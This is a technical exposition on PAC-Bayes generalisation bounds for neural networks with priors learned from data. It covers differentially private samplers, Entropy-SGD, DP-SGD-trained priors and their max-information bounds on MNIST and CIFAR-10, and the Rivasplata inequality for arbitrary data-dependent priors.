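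The 2-Wasserstein distance c between the distribution of SGLD's outputs and the Gibbs distribution is the root mean squared gap between SGLD outputs and exact Gibbs draws when the two are paired as closely as possible. By Markov's inequality, the squared gap exceeds c²/δ′ with probability at most δ′, so with probability at least 1 − δ′ the learner's w lies within c/√δ′ of its paired Gibbs draw w\*, which is private. Dziugaite (2018) states this version of the result most plainly in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis that contains this work.

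The bound on D loosens as δ′ shrinks. If c is 0.1σ, then D is at most 1 for δ′ = 0.01 and at most 10 for δ′ = 0.0001. In the published reviews of Dziugaite and Roy's paper, one referee called this a major weakness because it rules out bounds that hold with very high probability. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the dependence on δ′ is poor, but add that some samplers converge exponentially fast, so a learner could make up for a small δ′ by running such a sampler longer.

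| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| One exact Gibbs draw is private with ε = 2τΔ/n | Proved |
| The bound holds for a Gaussian prior around a private centre | Proved |
| A centre near a private one adds at most D²/2 + D√(2τΔ) to the KL term | Proved, with the repair above |
| SGLD comes within any chosen distance c in a number of steps polynomial in 1/c | Assumed |
| The SGLD runs in the experiments had come close enough | Assumed, and not measurable in practice |

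Dziugaite and Roy (2018) wrote in their proceedings abstract that the SGLD prior gives a valid bound "due to control" of the Wasserstein distance. Their later revision has "given control", which more accurately presents that control as a condition. Existing convergence theorems, such as that of Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), require the gradient to pull the weights back when they are far from the origin. The number of steps may also grow exponentially with τ, because Langevin dynamics needs a time of order e^(τh) to cross a barrier of height h between two valleys of the loss. At τ = 1,000, a barrier of only 0.05 gives e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

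The experiments also have a smaller problem. Dziugaite and Roy describe the target of their first training stage as a Gibbs distribution with a uniform base measure, but no such distribution exists over the whole weight space. The loss never exceeds 4, so exp(−τL̃) is at least e^(−4τ) everywhere and its integral is infinite. A Gaussian base measure, which their theoretical result assumes and which amounts to weight decay, would fix this.

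### A rival bound that drops the KL term

In *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010) had already found a way to use the data distribution without learning a prior. Their posterior is the Gibbs distribution with weights exp(−τL̂(h)), and their prior, taken from Catoni's work, has weights exp(−τL(h)). The learner cannot compute this prior but can bound its distance from the posterior. Dziugaite and Roy compared their bound with the 2013 journal version of this work.

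The logarithm of Q/P is τ(L − L̂) plus a constant from the two normalising factors. Jensen's inequality limits that constant and gives

KL(Q, P) ≤ τ · [(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) − (L(P) − L̂(P))].

Both gaps on the right are between risk and empirical risk, and the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound with prior P limits both at once. With ℓ = ln(2√n/δ) and Pinsker's inequality, the gap for Q is at most √((KL(Q, P) + ℓ)/(2n)) and the gap for P is at most √(ℓ/(2n)). The KL term is now on both sides, and solving for it gives

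KL(Q, P) ≤ τ√(2ℓ/n) + τ²/(2n).

With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (τ√(2ℓ/n) + τ²/(2n) + ℓ) / n.

The right-hand side contains only τ, n and δ, so a learner can evaluate it before training without estimating the KL divergence. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita (2016) later refined bounds of this kind in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework* and showed how to tune the prior and posterior on the observed sample.

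The drawback is that the bound's right-hand side is the same for every data distribution. Suppose that at some τ the Gibbs posterior would fit random labels perfectly. With ten classes, its risk would be 0.9 and its empirical risk 0, so the left-hand side would be ln 10, or about 2.3. Since the bound also holds for random labels, its right-hand side must be at least 2.3 at this τ. The right-hand side is the same for true labels, so the bound is vacuous for them too, even if the network generalises well.

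The formula is for losses between 0 and 1, so τΔ replaces τ for the bounded cross-entropy loss. With Δ = 4, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.005 at τ = 1,000, 0.034 at τ = 3,000 and 2.9 at τ = 30,000. It passes 2.3 at about τ = 26,000.

A Gibbs posterior should begin to fit random labels near τ = n. The posterior gives each network a weight proportional to exp(−τL̃). Averaged over random labels, exp(−τL̃) is a product with one factor per example. Each factor is the average of p^(τ/n) over the possible labels, where p is the network's adjusted probability for the label. At τ = n, the product is the same for all networks, because each network's adjusted probabilities add up to the same total. Below n, the exponent is less than 1 and the product is larger for networks that spread their probability evenly. Above n, it is larger for confident networks, which are the ones that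 can memorise labels.

### The experiments on SYNTH and MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy tested both bounds on MNIST and on SYNTH, a small artificial dataset of four-dimensional Gaussian vectors labelled by a linear rule. They ran SGLD without momentum or batch normalisation, since these would have changed the distribution SGLD approaches.

For the Lever bound they trained with one fixed τ for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Training seemed to settle within about 10 epochs, and the extra time was meant to expose any failure to converge. For the private bound they trained in two stages:

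- In stage one, SGLD ran at a low inverse temperature τ₁, and its final weights w₀ became the centre of the prior.
- SGLD then continued from w₀ while τ rose gradually to a higher value τ₂, with a penalty on the squared distance from w₀. The result approximates a draw from the Gibbs posterior built on the prior.

Only τ₁ affects privacy, because the posterior need not be private.

| | SYNTH | MNIST |
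|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50 | 50,000 |
| Held-out examples | 100 | 10,000 |
| Network | one hidden layer of 100 units | three layers, 600 units per hidden layer |
| Stage-one inverse temperature τ₁ | 1 | 1,000 |
| Stage-one epochs | 100 | 500 |
| Variance of the prior | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| ε = 2τ₁Δ/n | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Privacy cost at δ = 0.05 | 0.046 | 0.014 |

On MNIST with random labels, the network learned nothing for τ below about 1,000, and its training error stayed near 0.9. Once τ exceeded the number of training examples, the network overfitted heavily and the Lever bound rose steeply. With true labels, the training error fell towards zero as τ grew. The gap between test and training error widened for τ between 10,000 and 1,000,000 and then narrowed, while the Lever bound kept rising and became vacuous.

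SYNTH showed the same transition under random labels, and the Lever bound was vacuous beyond it. With true labels, the private bound continued to follow the error past that point and became loose only at high τ₂. Learning the prior may account for little of this improvement. At τ₁ = 1, exp(−τ₁L̃) varies by at most a factor of e^4, about 55, across all weights, so the 50 examples had little influence on w₀. The private bound also keeps the actual KL term, which the Lever bound replaces with a worst case. A fixed Gaussian prior would also have kept this term, without a privacy penalty, but Dziugaite and Roy did not include one in the comparison.

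On MNIST they evaluated the private bound at only four values of τ₂, because estimating the KL term was so difficult.

| τ₂ | 3,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | printed as "4" |
| Private bound | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Lever bound | 0.26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last test error, 4, is a misprint, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. The same figure appears in the conference paper, the revision and Dziugaite's thesis. A value of 0.04 would fit the trend, but it cannot be confirmed from any of the three.

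The private bound is smaller than the Lever bound at the first three settings, and it remains nonvacuous at two settings where the Lever bound is 1. But the private bound increases as the classifier becomes more accurate. Between τ₂ = 3,000 and τ₂ = 100,000, the test error halves and the bound triples, so choosing τ₂ to minimise the bound would select the least accurate of these classifiers.

No bound in these experiments fell below the measured test error. Dziugaite and Roy suggested that either SGLD may have come close enough to its limit, or the bounds may have been so loose that they hid any failure to converge. The second explanation is hard to rule out for the MNIST table, where the bounds were up to ten times the test error.

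### Why the KL estimate is loose

For a Gibbs posterior Q with inverse temperature τ and prior P, the KL term is

KL(Q, P) = −τ · L̃(Q) − ln Z, where Z = P[exp(−τL̃)].

The learner has to estimate both parts, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the bound. Samples of Q from an unconverged SGLD run tend to have too high a training loss, which would make the first part too negative and the KL term too small. Dziugaite and Roy therefore replaced the first part by zero. If the true training loss of Q were 0.1 at τ = 30,000, the replacement would add 3,000 to the KL estimate and 0.06 to the right-hand side of the bound.

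They estimated Z by averaging exp(−τL̃) over 100,000 weight vectors drawn from the prior. By Jensen's inequality, this estimate of −ln Z is too high on average, and it is very unlikely to fall far below the true value. The size of the overestimate depends on whether the draws include weights with a low loss. At high τ, the draw with the lowest training loss dominates the average, so the estimate is roughly τ times that loss.

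Suppose weights with a loss of 0.1 have a prior probability of e^(−5,000), and the best of the 100,000 draws has a loss of 0.4. At τ = 30,000, the rare weights contribute e^(−8,000) to Z, so −ln Z is at most 8,000. The draws give an estimate of about 12,000, which is too high because finding one of the rare weights would take about e^5,000 draws.

The figures in the MNIST table fit this pattern. If the training error was about the same as the test error, the private bounds correspond to KL estimates of about 10,000 at τ₂ = 30,000 and 39,000 at τ₂ = 100,000. These estimates are 0.34 and 0.39 times τ₂, as expected if the best draws from the prior had training losses close to those ratios. Much of the bounds' looseness may therefore come from the KL estimates, and the experiment cannot show how tight the private bound would be with the true KL term.

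### Entropy-SGD

The second paper concerns a popular training method that turned out to learn its own prior. Chaudhari and colleagues had proposed Entropy-SGD in 2017 as an improvement on stochastic gradient descent. It looks for wide valleys of the training loss, on the theory that wide valleys generalise better. For a weight vector w, it maximises the local entropy

F(w) = ln ∫ exp(−τL̂(w′) − (τγ/2)‖w′ − w‖²) dw′,

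which is large when many weight vectors near w have a low loss. The constant γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The gradient of F points from w towards the average of nearby weights, weighted by exp(−τL̂), and the algorithm estimates this average by a short inner run of SGLD.

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, started from a linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound. For a fixed constant λ > 1/2 and a loss with range Δ, it limits the risk to

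[L̂(Q) + (λΔ/n) · (KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2λ)).

Let τ = n/(λΔ). For a given prior P, the Gibbs posterior minimises the bound, and for that posterior L̂(Q) + KL(Q, P)/τ equals −(1/τ) ln P[exp(−τL̂)]. If P is a Gaussian centred at w with variance 1/(τγ), then ln P[exp(−τL̂)] equals the local entropy F(w) plus a constant. Maximising the local entropy therefore moves the centre of the prior to where the bound is smallest.

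This makes the bound invalid, and Entropy-SGD overfitted in Dziugaite and Roy's tests, reaching zero training error on random labels. It overfitted partly because Chaudhari and colleagues had scaled down the noise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which is equivalent to raising τ to between 2 million and 200 million. Their argument that the local entropy is smoother than the training loss did not account for this change.

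Dziugaite and Roy fixed this by adding noise to the outer steps as well, so that w approximates a draw from a distribution proportional to exp(βF(w)), and called the new algorithm Entropy-SGLD. Replacing one example changes F by at most τΔ/n, so an exact draw is differentially private with ε = 2βτΔ/n. With β = 1, Δ = 4, n = 60,000 and τ = √n ≈ 245, ε is 0.033. The privacy term in this paper's version of the theorem is 2ε², or 0.002, and in the later version it is 0.0007.

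They tested it on a two-class version of MNIST, with digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other. A convolutional network trained with Entropy-SGLD had a test error of about 2%, almost equal to its training error, and the bound on the risk was about 3%. On the same kind of task, their 2017 bounds with a fixed prior centre had been 16–22%. Entropy-SGLD did not overfit random labels even after thousands of epochs. Two fully connected networks gave nearly identical results, although one had three times as many weights.

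These bounds rest on the same convergence assumption. Dziugaite and Roy call them optimistic because they omit the term for the remaining distance from the Gibbs distribution. The bounds also ignore errors from the inner SGLD runs. Dziugaite and Roy see the numbers as an indication of what a rigorous bound might achieve after a major advance in private optimisation. The companion paper's SYNTH and MNIST bounds have the same gap, so every neural network bound in the two papers depends on an unverified assumption about the sampler.

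Privacy also reduced accuracy. On standard ten-class MNIST the private networks had test errors of 3–8%, about five to ten times those of the best methods, and Entropy-SGLD learned much more slowly than Entropy-SGD. On two-class MNIST, Entropy-SGD at a noise level corresponding to τ = 20,000 generalised well on true labels and did not overfit random ones. At that τ, Entropy-SGLD with β = 1 would have ε = 2.7, and privacy alone would add 3.6 to the right-hand side of the 2018 bound. Dziugaite and Roy concluded that differential privacy may be too conservative for this purpose, and that a weaker notion of stability might allow lower error and tighter bounds.

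## Approximate privacy and priors trained by DP-SGD

The 2018 experiments took their private priors from samplers whose convergence nobody could verify. The usual way to train a neural network privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), whose guarantee covers the steps the computer actually takes. But DP-SGD does not satisfy pure privacy, which the 2018 theorem requires. Lampert and colleagues removed this obstacle in 2026 by bounding the max-information of algorithms that satisfy weaker forms of privacy.

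### Why Gaussian noise rules out pure privacy

DP-SGD protects the data with Gaussian noise. Suppose an algorithm publishes a number plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, and replacing one example moves the number from 0 to 1. An output x is then exp((x − 0.5)/16) times as likely with the new sample as with the old one. This ratio grows without limit as x increases, so the algorithm is not ε-private for any finite ε. But the ratio exceeds e only when x is above 16.5, and even with the new sample this happens about 5 times in 100,000.

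Approximate differential privacy makes an allowance for such rare outputs. An algorithm is (ε, δ_priv)-private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and every set O of outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ_priv.

Pure privacy is the case δ_priv = 0. A network can be trained with purely private noise, but the length of that noise grows in proportion to the number of weights d, while the length of Gaussian noise grows with √d. Pure privacy parameters also add up over the training steps, while under approximate privacy ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

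### The steps of DP-SGD

Adding noise to the final weights is impractical for a deep network, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can move them. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, instead limit the influence of each example within every step:

1. Draw a random batch by including each of the n examples independently with a fixed probability, a scheme known as Poisson subsampling.
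2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each example in the batch separately. If a gradient is longer than a threshold C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small step against the result.

Clipping ensures that replacing one example changes the sum in step 3 by at most 2C, however unusual the example is. The noise hides a change of this size. Random batches strengthen privacy further, because an observer cannot tell whether a given example was used in a step.

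The learner must then compute the total privacy loss over all the steps, which Abadi and colleagues do with the moments accountant. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities under two neighbouring samples. The accountant tracks the averages of exponentials of this loss. The logarithms of these averages add up from step to step, and the accountant converts the total into ε and δ_priv. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ_priv = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26, whereas the best earlier method gives 9.34.

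### Rényi privacy

Rényi differential privacy turns the quantity that the accountant tracks into a definition. For a number α > 1, the Rényi divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_α(P, Q) = ln(E_Q[(P/Q)^α]) / (α − 1).

An algorithm is (α, r)-Rényi private if the Rényi divergence of order α between its output distributions on any two neighbouring samples is at most r. As α approaches 1, this divergence approaches the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two distributions. As α grows, it approaches the largest log-ratio, which pure differential privacy bounds.

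Gaussian noise with multiplier σ has r = α/(2σ²) for every α, if σ is the noise's standard deviation divided by the largest change that one example can cause. The values of r add up over repeated steps. An (α, r)-Rényi private algorithm is also (ε, δ_priv)-private with

ε = r + ln(1/δ_priv) / (α − 1)

for any δ_priv. With σ = 10 and δ_priv = 10⁻⁵, the best α gives ε = 0.48 for one release. For 100 releases from the same sample, adding the separate guarantees would give ε = 48, but adding the values of r first and then converting gives 5.3.

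The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a later accountant that tracks Rényi privacy for steps on random subsamples with several kinds of noise.

### The 2016 bound and its hidden constants

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, first extended the link between privacy and max-information to approximate privacy. They wanted to correct p-values for hypotheses that an analyst chooses after seeing the data. For independent examples, ε up to 1/2 and δ_priv below ε, they proved that the approximate max-information is at most of order

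nε² + n√(δ_priv/ε)

when the slack b is e^(−nε²) plus a term of order n√(δ_priv/ε). The rate in ε matches the result for pure privacy, but a learner cannot compute a risk bound from this theorem, because it leaves the constants unspecified. The steps of the proof suggest a leading term of roughly 80nε², compared with nε²/2 for pure privacy. At ε = 0.1, that would add 0.8 to the right-hand side of the PAC-Bayes bound, so even a network with no training errors would have a risk bound of 0.55.

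The theorem also fixes b instead of letting the learner choose it. For n = 60,000, b is at most 0.025 only if ε is at least 0.008, so the theorem does not cover very strong privacy. At ε = 0.1, δ_priv would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴, before allowing for the unspecified constants.

Rogers and colleagues also showed that the examples must be independent. Their counterexample uses an error-correcting code, a set of samples of n yes/no answers, called codewords, in which any two differ in many places. The algorithm finds the codeword nearest to the sample, adds Laplace noise to the distance, and publishes the codeword if the noisy distance is small. Changing one answer in a sample near a codeword doesn't change which codeword is nearest, so the algorithm satisfies approximate privacy. If the answers are independent coin flips, the sample is almost never near a codeword, so the algorithm almost always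 publishes nothing. But if the sample is always a codeword, it publishes the whole sample almost every time.

This can happen even when the original examples are independent. A first algorithm can publish a short description of a code that contains the sample, and the private algorithm can then use that code. For a billion coin flips, ε = 0.5 and δ_priv = 10⁻¹², a description of about 57,000 bits is enough to recover all of them. A learner who uses the sample to design the training procedure and then runs DP-SGD on the same sample therefore cannot apply a max-information bound to the DP-SGD step alone. Pure privacy avoids this problem because its worst-case limit nε holds for any distribution of samples.

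### Explicit bounds for approximate and Rényi privacy

For independent examples and an (ε, δ_priv)-private algorithm, Lampert and colleagues prove that the approximate max-information is at most the smaller of nε and

nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/b₀)/2) + c · nδ_priv/b₀,

where b₀ = b − nδ_priv must be positive. The factor c is e^(2ε) + ε − 1 + e^(√(32 ln(1/b₀)/n)), which is close to 1 for small ε and large n. If b equals nδ_priv exactly, only the limit nε remains.

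The proof splits the log-ratio between the actual sample and an independent one into n contributions, one per example. Each contribution measures how much likelier an example's value becomes once the output and the earlier examples are known. Under pure privacy, the contributions from an example's possible values lie within an interval of length ε. The ratios whose logarithms are these contributions must average to 1 over the data distribution. These two facts limit the average contribution to ε²/8, which explains the leading term. Under approximate privacy, a few ratios can exceed e^ε. The proof cuts them off at that value, which discards a probability of at most δ_priv per example. The slack b must cover the total, nδ_priv.

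With n = 60,000, ε = 0.1 and b = 0.025, the limit is 108 under pure privacy. It rises to 110 for δ_priv = 10⁻⁷ and to 154 for δ_priv = 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is close to the largest δ_priv the theorem allows.

To show that the condition on b is unavoidable, Lampert and colleagues consider an algorithm that usually publishes nothing. With probability nδ_priv, it picks one of the n examples at random and publishes the example and its position. Replacing one example affects the output only if the algorithm picks that example, which has probability δ_priv, so the algorithm is (0, δ_priv)-private. Suppose each example is equally likely to be any of M values. A published example always matches the real sample, but it matches an independent sample with probability only 1/M. For b below nδ_priv, the approximate max-information is therefore at least

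ln M + ln(1 − b/(nδ_priv)),

which has no upper limit as M grows. If the examples were images of 784 pixels with 256 equally likely shades per pixel, ln M would be 4,347.

Abadi and colleagues recommend a δ_priv below 1/n, but a max-information bound requires one below b/n, which is forty times smaller for b = 0.025. Their example with δ_priv = 10⁻⁵ would give no bound for MNIST's 60,000 images, since nδ_priv is 0.6. This restriction applies to max-information, not to every PAC-Bayes bound. As explained earlier, a prior that depends on one published example does little harm.

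The Rényi version allows any b between 0 and 1, because an algorithm that is (α, r)-Rényi private satisfies approximate privacy for every δ_priv, however small. Let

v = (n/8) · (r + ln(8/b)/(α − 1))².

Then the approximate max-information is at most

v + 2√(v ln(2/b)) + ln(2/b)/(α − 1).

The bracketed expression in the definition of v acts as an effective ε, so the leading term is again nε²/8. A second limit, n(r + ln(1/b)/(α − 1)), is smaller when privacy is weak. The learner can calculate the bound for many values of α and keep the best.

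### Sharper bounds for Gaussian noise

Lampert and colleagues get smaller limits by using the exact form of the noise. Suppose an algorithm computes a vector from the sample and adds Gaussian noise Z. Measure lengths in units of the noise's standard deviation, and let D be the difference between the vector and its average over samples. The log-ratio is then at most

½‖D‖² + ½E‖D‖² + ⟨D, Z⟩.

Thus the output reveals little about the sample if the vector is usually close to its average. The 2018 theorem for stable algorithms also uses the distance between the vector and its average. Lampert and colleagues prove that the mean of ‖D‖² is at most n/(2σ²), half the bound from the earlier argument.

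With ν = n/(4σ²) and L = ln(1/b), the resulting limit on the approximate max-information is

2ν + (ν/2 + √(ν²/4 + ν)) · L + √(2(ν² + 2ν)L).

Minimising numerically over one parameter gives a smaller value than the Rényi bound, for example 15 instead of 21 when n = 60,000, σ = 100 and b = 0.025. With the same values, converting the noise to approximate privacy by the standard formula and then applying the general theorem gives about 45.

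In the earlier example, training returned the average of 60,000 vectors and the prior had a spread of 0.01. With 1,000 coordinates, Gaussian noise lowers the smallest total of the privacy term and the KL term due to the noise from 460 under pure privacy to about 55, at a noise multiplier σ of about 70. With a million coordinates, the smallest total is about 1,600, compared with 5,000 for a fixed prior at zero. The KL term grows with dσ² and the privacy term, through the max-information, with n/σ², so the smallest total grows only with √d.

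This bound suits algorithms for which the effect of one example on the result has a known limit, such as regularised logistic regression. Deep networks need a bound for DP-SGD itself. Lampert and colleagues prove one for streaming DP-SGD, which goes through the data once in T separate batches of m examples each. The proof requires each batch to be independent of the weights that it updates, and this would not hold if an example could appear twice. With ν = m/(4σ²), the approximate max-information is at most

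4Tν + 2(ν + √(ν² + ν)) · L + 2√((4ν² + 2ν)TL).

The first term equals n/σ². The other terms shrink when the learner uses more, smaller batches, but each batch adds fresh noise, so many small batches give a worse model. With σ = 10 and b = 0.00045, the numerical version of the bound is 1,381 for 12 batches of 5,000 images and would be about 700 for 60,000 batches of one image.

The bound covers all the noisy updates, not just the final weights. The learner can therefore use any update rule, including momentum or the Adam optimiser, and can build the prior from several stages of training.

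### The PAC-Bayes bound and the corollary

Any of these limits can replace the pure-privacy terms in the theorem of Dziugaite and Roy. If I is the limit for b = δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q, P_S) + I + ln(4√n/δ)) / n.

In the corollary, the posterior equals the prior, so only I and the logarithm remain in the numerator. The prior can put all its probability on the network that DP-SGD returns, in which case the corollary bounds the risk of that single network without adding noise to the trained weights.

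### Priors trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lampert and colleagues used DP-SGD to train a network with 1.2 million weights on MNIST and centred a Gaussian prior on the trained weights. They then trained a Gaussian posterior on the same 60,000 images, without privacy noise, to minimise the bound.

The experiments covered up to 100 combinations of clipping threshold, learning rate and number of passes, and ten prior variances. A union bound accounts for the choice by dividing a total slack of 0.045 among the 100 combinations. This leaves b = 0.00045 for each and raises the logarithm in the numerator to about 19.

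The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is estimated by subtracting the max-information and the logarithm from the reported total.

| Prior | Private network: training error | Private network: risk at most | Posterior: training error | Posterior: risk at most | Max-information at most | KL term, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen without data | – | – | 0.104 | 0.325 | – | 8,150 |
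| Streaming DP-SGD | 0.238 | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.273 | 1,381 | 640 |
| DP-SGD with Poisson subsampling | 0.164 | 0.248 | 0.144 | 0.233 | 1,224 | 260 |

Both private priors give better bounds than the prior chosen without data, although their posteriors make more training errors. Streaming DP-SGD reduces the KL term by about 7,500 but adds 1,381 in max-information. The figures for the prior chosen without data come from the published results of García-Pérez and colleagues, and so from separate training runs.

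Poisson subsampling did better than streaming because it allows several passes through the data and gives stronger privacy for the same noise. The streaming theorem does not cover overlapping batches, so Lampert and colleagues used the Rényi bound for Poisson subsampling. Standard software measures the effect of adding or removing an example, while the max-information theorems concern replacing one. For Gaussian noise, converting from the first to the second roughly quadruples r. The resulting limit of 1,224 corresponds to an effective ε of about 0.37.

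For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, they trained three convolutional networks with Poisson subsampling.

| Weights | Private network: training error | Private network: risk at most | Posterior, private prior: training error | Posterior, private prior: risk at most | Posterior, prior without data: training error | Posterior, prior without data: risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
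| 9,946 | 0.705 | 0.780 | 0.534 | 0.716 | 0.591 | 0.738 |
| 5,851,338 | 0.748 | 0.797 | 0.629 | 0.782 | – | vacuous |
| 13,193,930 | 0.782 | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.757 | – | vacuous |

For the smallest network, the private prior barely helps. Its total penalty is higher than that of the prior chosen without data (about 3,700 compared with 2,550), and the bound is lower only because the posterior fits the training data better. For the two larger networks, the private prior turns a vacuous bound into one somewhat below 0.9, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Lampert and colleagues believe that these are the first nonvacuous bounds for networks of this size obtained without compressing the network or setting data aside.

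The best MNIST bound, 0.233, is looser than the 0.21 that Dziugaite and Roy reported in 2018, but it applies to the algorithm as Lampert and colleagues ran it and does not require a sampler to have converged.

### Noise, accuracy and sample size

The certified networks had training errors of 14–24% on MNIST and 53–78% on CIFAR-10, whereas ordinary training brings the error of such networks close to zero. Much of the difference comes from the noise. The max-information of 1,381 in the streaming experiment matches a clipping threshold of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 10. With these settings, the 5,000 clipped gradients in a batch add up to a vector of length at most 500, while the noise over 1.2 million weights has a length of about 1,095. Because the noise points in a random direction, training still makes progress, but slowly. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* reports that DP-SGD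 commonly causes a significant loss of performance and is very sensitive to settings such as the clipping threshold.

Weaker privacy would allow better networks, but at ε = 2 even a network with no training errors would have a risk bound of at least 0.39.

Lampert and colleagues caution practitioners against using their results as a guide. The bounds hold for every data distribution and every way of deriving a model from the data, so they are conservative and often loose. The tables contain no test errors, so they do not show how much of the gap between training error and bound is real overfitting. The sharper streaming analysis covers only fixed-size batches that do not overlap. Lampert and colleagues expect it could be extended to random batches and to noise correlated between steps, which can give the same privacy with less damage to the model.

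Other researchers have recently studied private learners through mutual information. *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality* (Liu, Shiu and colleagues, 2026) looks for sharper bounds on the generalisation error of private algorithms. *Residual-Information Generalization Bounds Under Selective Privacy* (October 2026) combines privacy for the sensitive part of the data with a limit on what the learner retains about the rest. Limits on mutual information are hard to use in a PAC-Bayes bound that must hold with high probability. Rogers and colleagues prove that a mutual information of m bits guarantees an approximate max-information of at most (m + 0.54)/b bits, which is about 142 bits when m = 3 and b = 0.025.

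As with the 2018 theorem, more data alone cannot make the streaming bound tight, because its leading term contributes 1/σ² whatever the sample size. Lampert and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy is the more promising route to a guarantee, and add that a larger sample can make more noise tolerable. For example, a learner with ten times as many examples, in batches ten times as large, could raise the noise multiplier by a factor of √10. The max-information bound would stay the same, its contribution to the right-hand side would fall to a tenth, and the noise in the average gradient would fall to about a third.

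## Bounds that allow any data-dependent prior

Besides using max-information, one can justify a prior learned from the sample by bounding the mean of Z(S) directly, without swapping the order of averages, a step that requires a fixed prior. Rivasplata and colleagues turned this idea into a general inequality in 2020, and Maurer found a simple way to apply it in 2024.

### The inequality

Rivasplata and colleagues treat the prior and the posterior alike, as rules that turn each sample S into a distribution over predictors. They call such rules stochastic kernels. A fixed prior is a rule that returns the same distribution for every sample. Let P_S and Q_S be the distributions that the two rules return for S, and let f(S, h) be any function of the sample and a predictor. Define

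ξ = E_S E_{P_S}[e^f(S, h)],

the average of e^f over samples and over predictors drawn from the prior that each sample produces. Then with probability at least 1 − δ

E_{Q_S}[f] ≤ KL(Q_S, P_S) + ln(ξ/δ).

The proof has two steps. First, E_{Q_S}[f] − KL(Q_S, P_S) is at most ln E_{P_S}[e^f] for every sample, by the change of measure. Second, the average E_{P_S}[e^f] is positive and has mean ξ, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds ξ/δ with probability at most δ. Neither step requires bounded losses, independent examples or a fixed prior.

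With f = n · kl, ξ is the mean of Z(S). This mean is at most 2√n for a fixed prior, but it is 2^n when the lookup table is used as its own prior. The hard part is therefore bounding ξ for a particular prior.

Rivasplata and colleagues also apply the inequality to linear regression with the square loss, which has no upper limit. For a Gaussian prior centred at zero, they compute the average of e^f exactly instead of using Markov's inequality, so their bound holds with probability one. However, the bound contains the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix of the inputs, which a learner does not know.

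### One learning rule or all posteriors

The 2020 paper states the inequality for one posterior rule fixed in advance, to make the posterior's dependence on the sample explicit. Maurer restates it for all posteriors at once, as in the ordinary bound, which is possible because Markov's inequality again involves only the prior.

The rule does have to be fixed when the learner wants a guarantee for a single predictor H, drawn once from Q_S and then used for every input. For this case Rivasplata and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw,

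f(S, H) ≤ ln(Q_S(H) / P_S(H)) + ln(ξ/δ).

Suppose the learner draws 100 predictors from Q_S and keeps the one with the fewest training errors. That predictor no longer follows Q_S, but its distribution gives any set of predictors at most 100 times the probability that Q_S does. Adding ln 100 ≈ 4.6 to the right-hand side therefore makes the bound valid again.

### A Gibbs prior computed from the whole sample

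The main example in the 2020 paper is a Gibbs prior whose weights use the empirical risk on all n examples. (The paper writes γ for the inverse temperature τ.) Rivasplata and colleagues take f = √n · (L(h) − L̂(h)) and prove that, for losses between 0 and 1,

ln ξ ≤ 2(1 + 2τ/√n) + ln(1 + √e).

The proof compares the prior's predictors with a predictor drawn without using the sample. For the independent predictor, Hoeffding's inequality limits the relevant average to 1 + √e, and ln(1 + √e) is about 0.97. The rest of the proof uses the stability of the Gibbs distribution after reweighting by e^f. Let g be the average amount by which the loss on a new example exceeds the loss on a training example. Equivalently, g is the average drop in the loss on an example when that example enters the sample. The KL divergence between the reweighted distributions for two neighbouring samples averages at most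 (1/√n + 2τ/n) · g, and the change in loss is at most the square root of twice that divergence. So g ≤ √(2(1/√n + 2τ/n) · g), which gives g ≤ 2(1/√n + 2τ/n). Multiplying by √n gives the leading term.

The published proof has a gap. It treats the reweighted prior as a probability distribution for each sample, but the weights add up to 1 only on average over samples. A different argument closes the gap:

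- Reweight the joint distribution of sample and predictor by e^f. Let K be the KL divergence of the reweighted sample from an ordinary one, and I the mutual information between the reweighted sample and predictor.
- Then ln ξ is at most the reweighted mean of f minus K. By Hoeffding's inequality that mean is at most √((K + I)/2).
- Given the sample, the reweighted predictor still follows a Gibbs distribution, with inverse temperature τ + √n. This implies that I is at most (1 + τ/√n) · (√((K + I)/2) + √(K/2)).

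Solving these inequalities gives ln ξ ≤ 5/8 + τ/(2√n). This is smaller than the 2020 limit for every τ, so the lemma is true, but its constants are larger than necessary.

Substituting the 2020 limit into the inequality gives, for every posterior Q,

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ [KL(Q, P_S) + 2(1 + 2τ/√n) + ln((1 + √e)/δ)] / √n.

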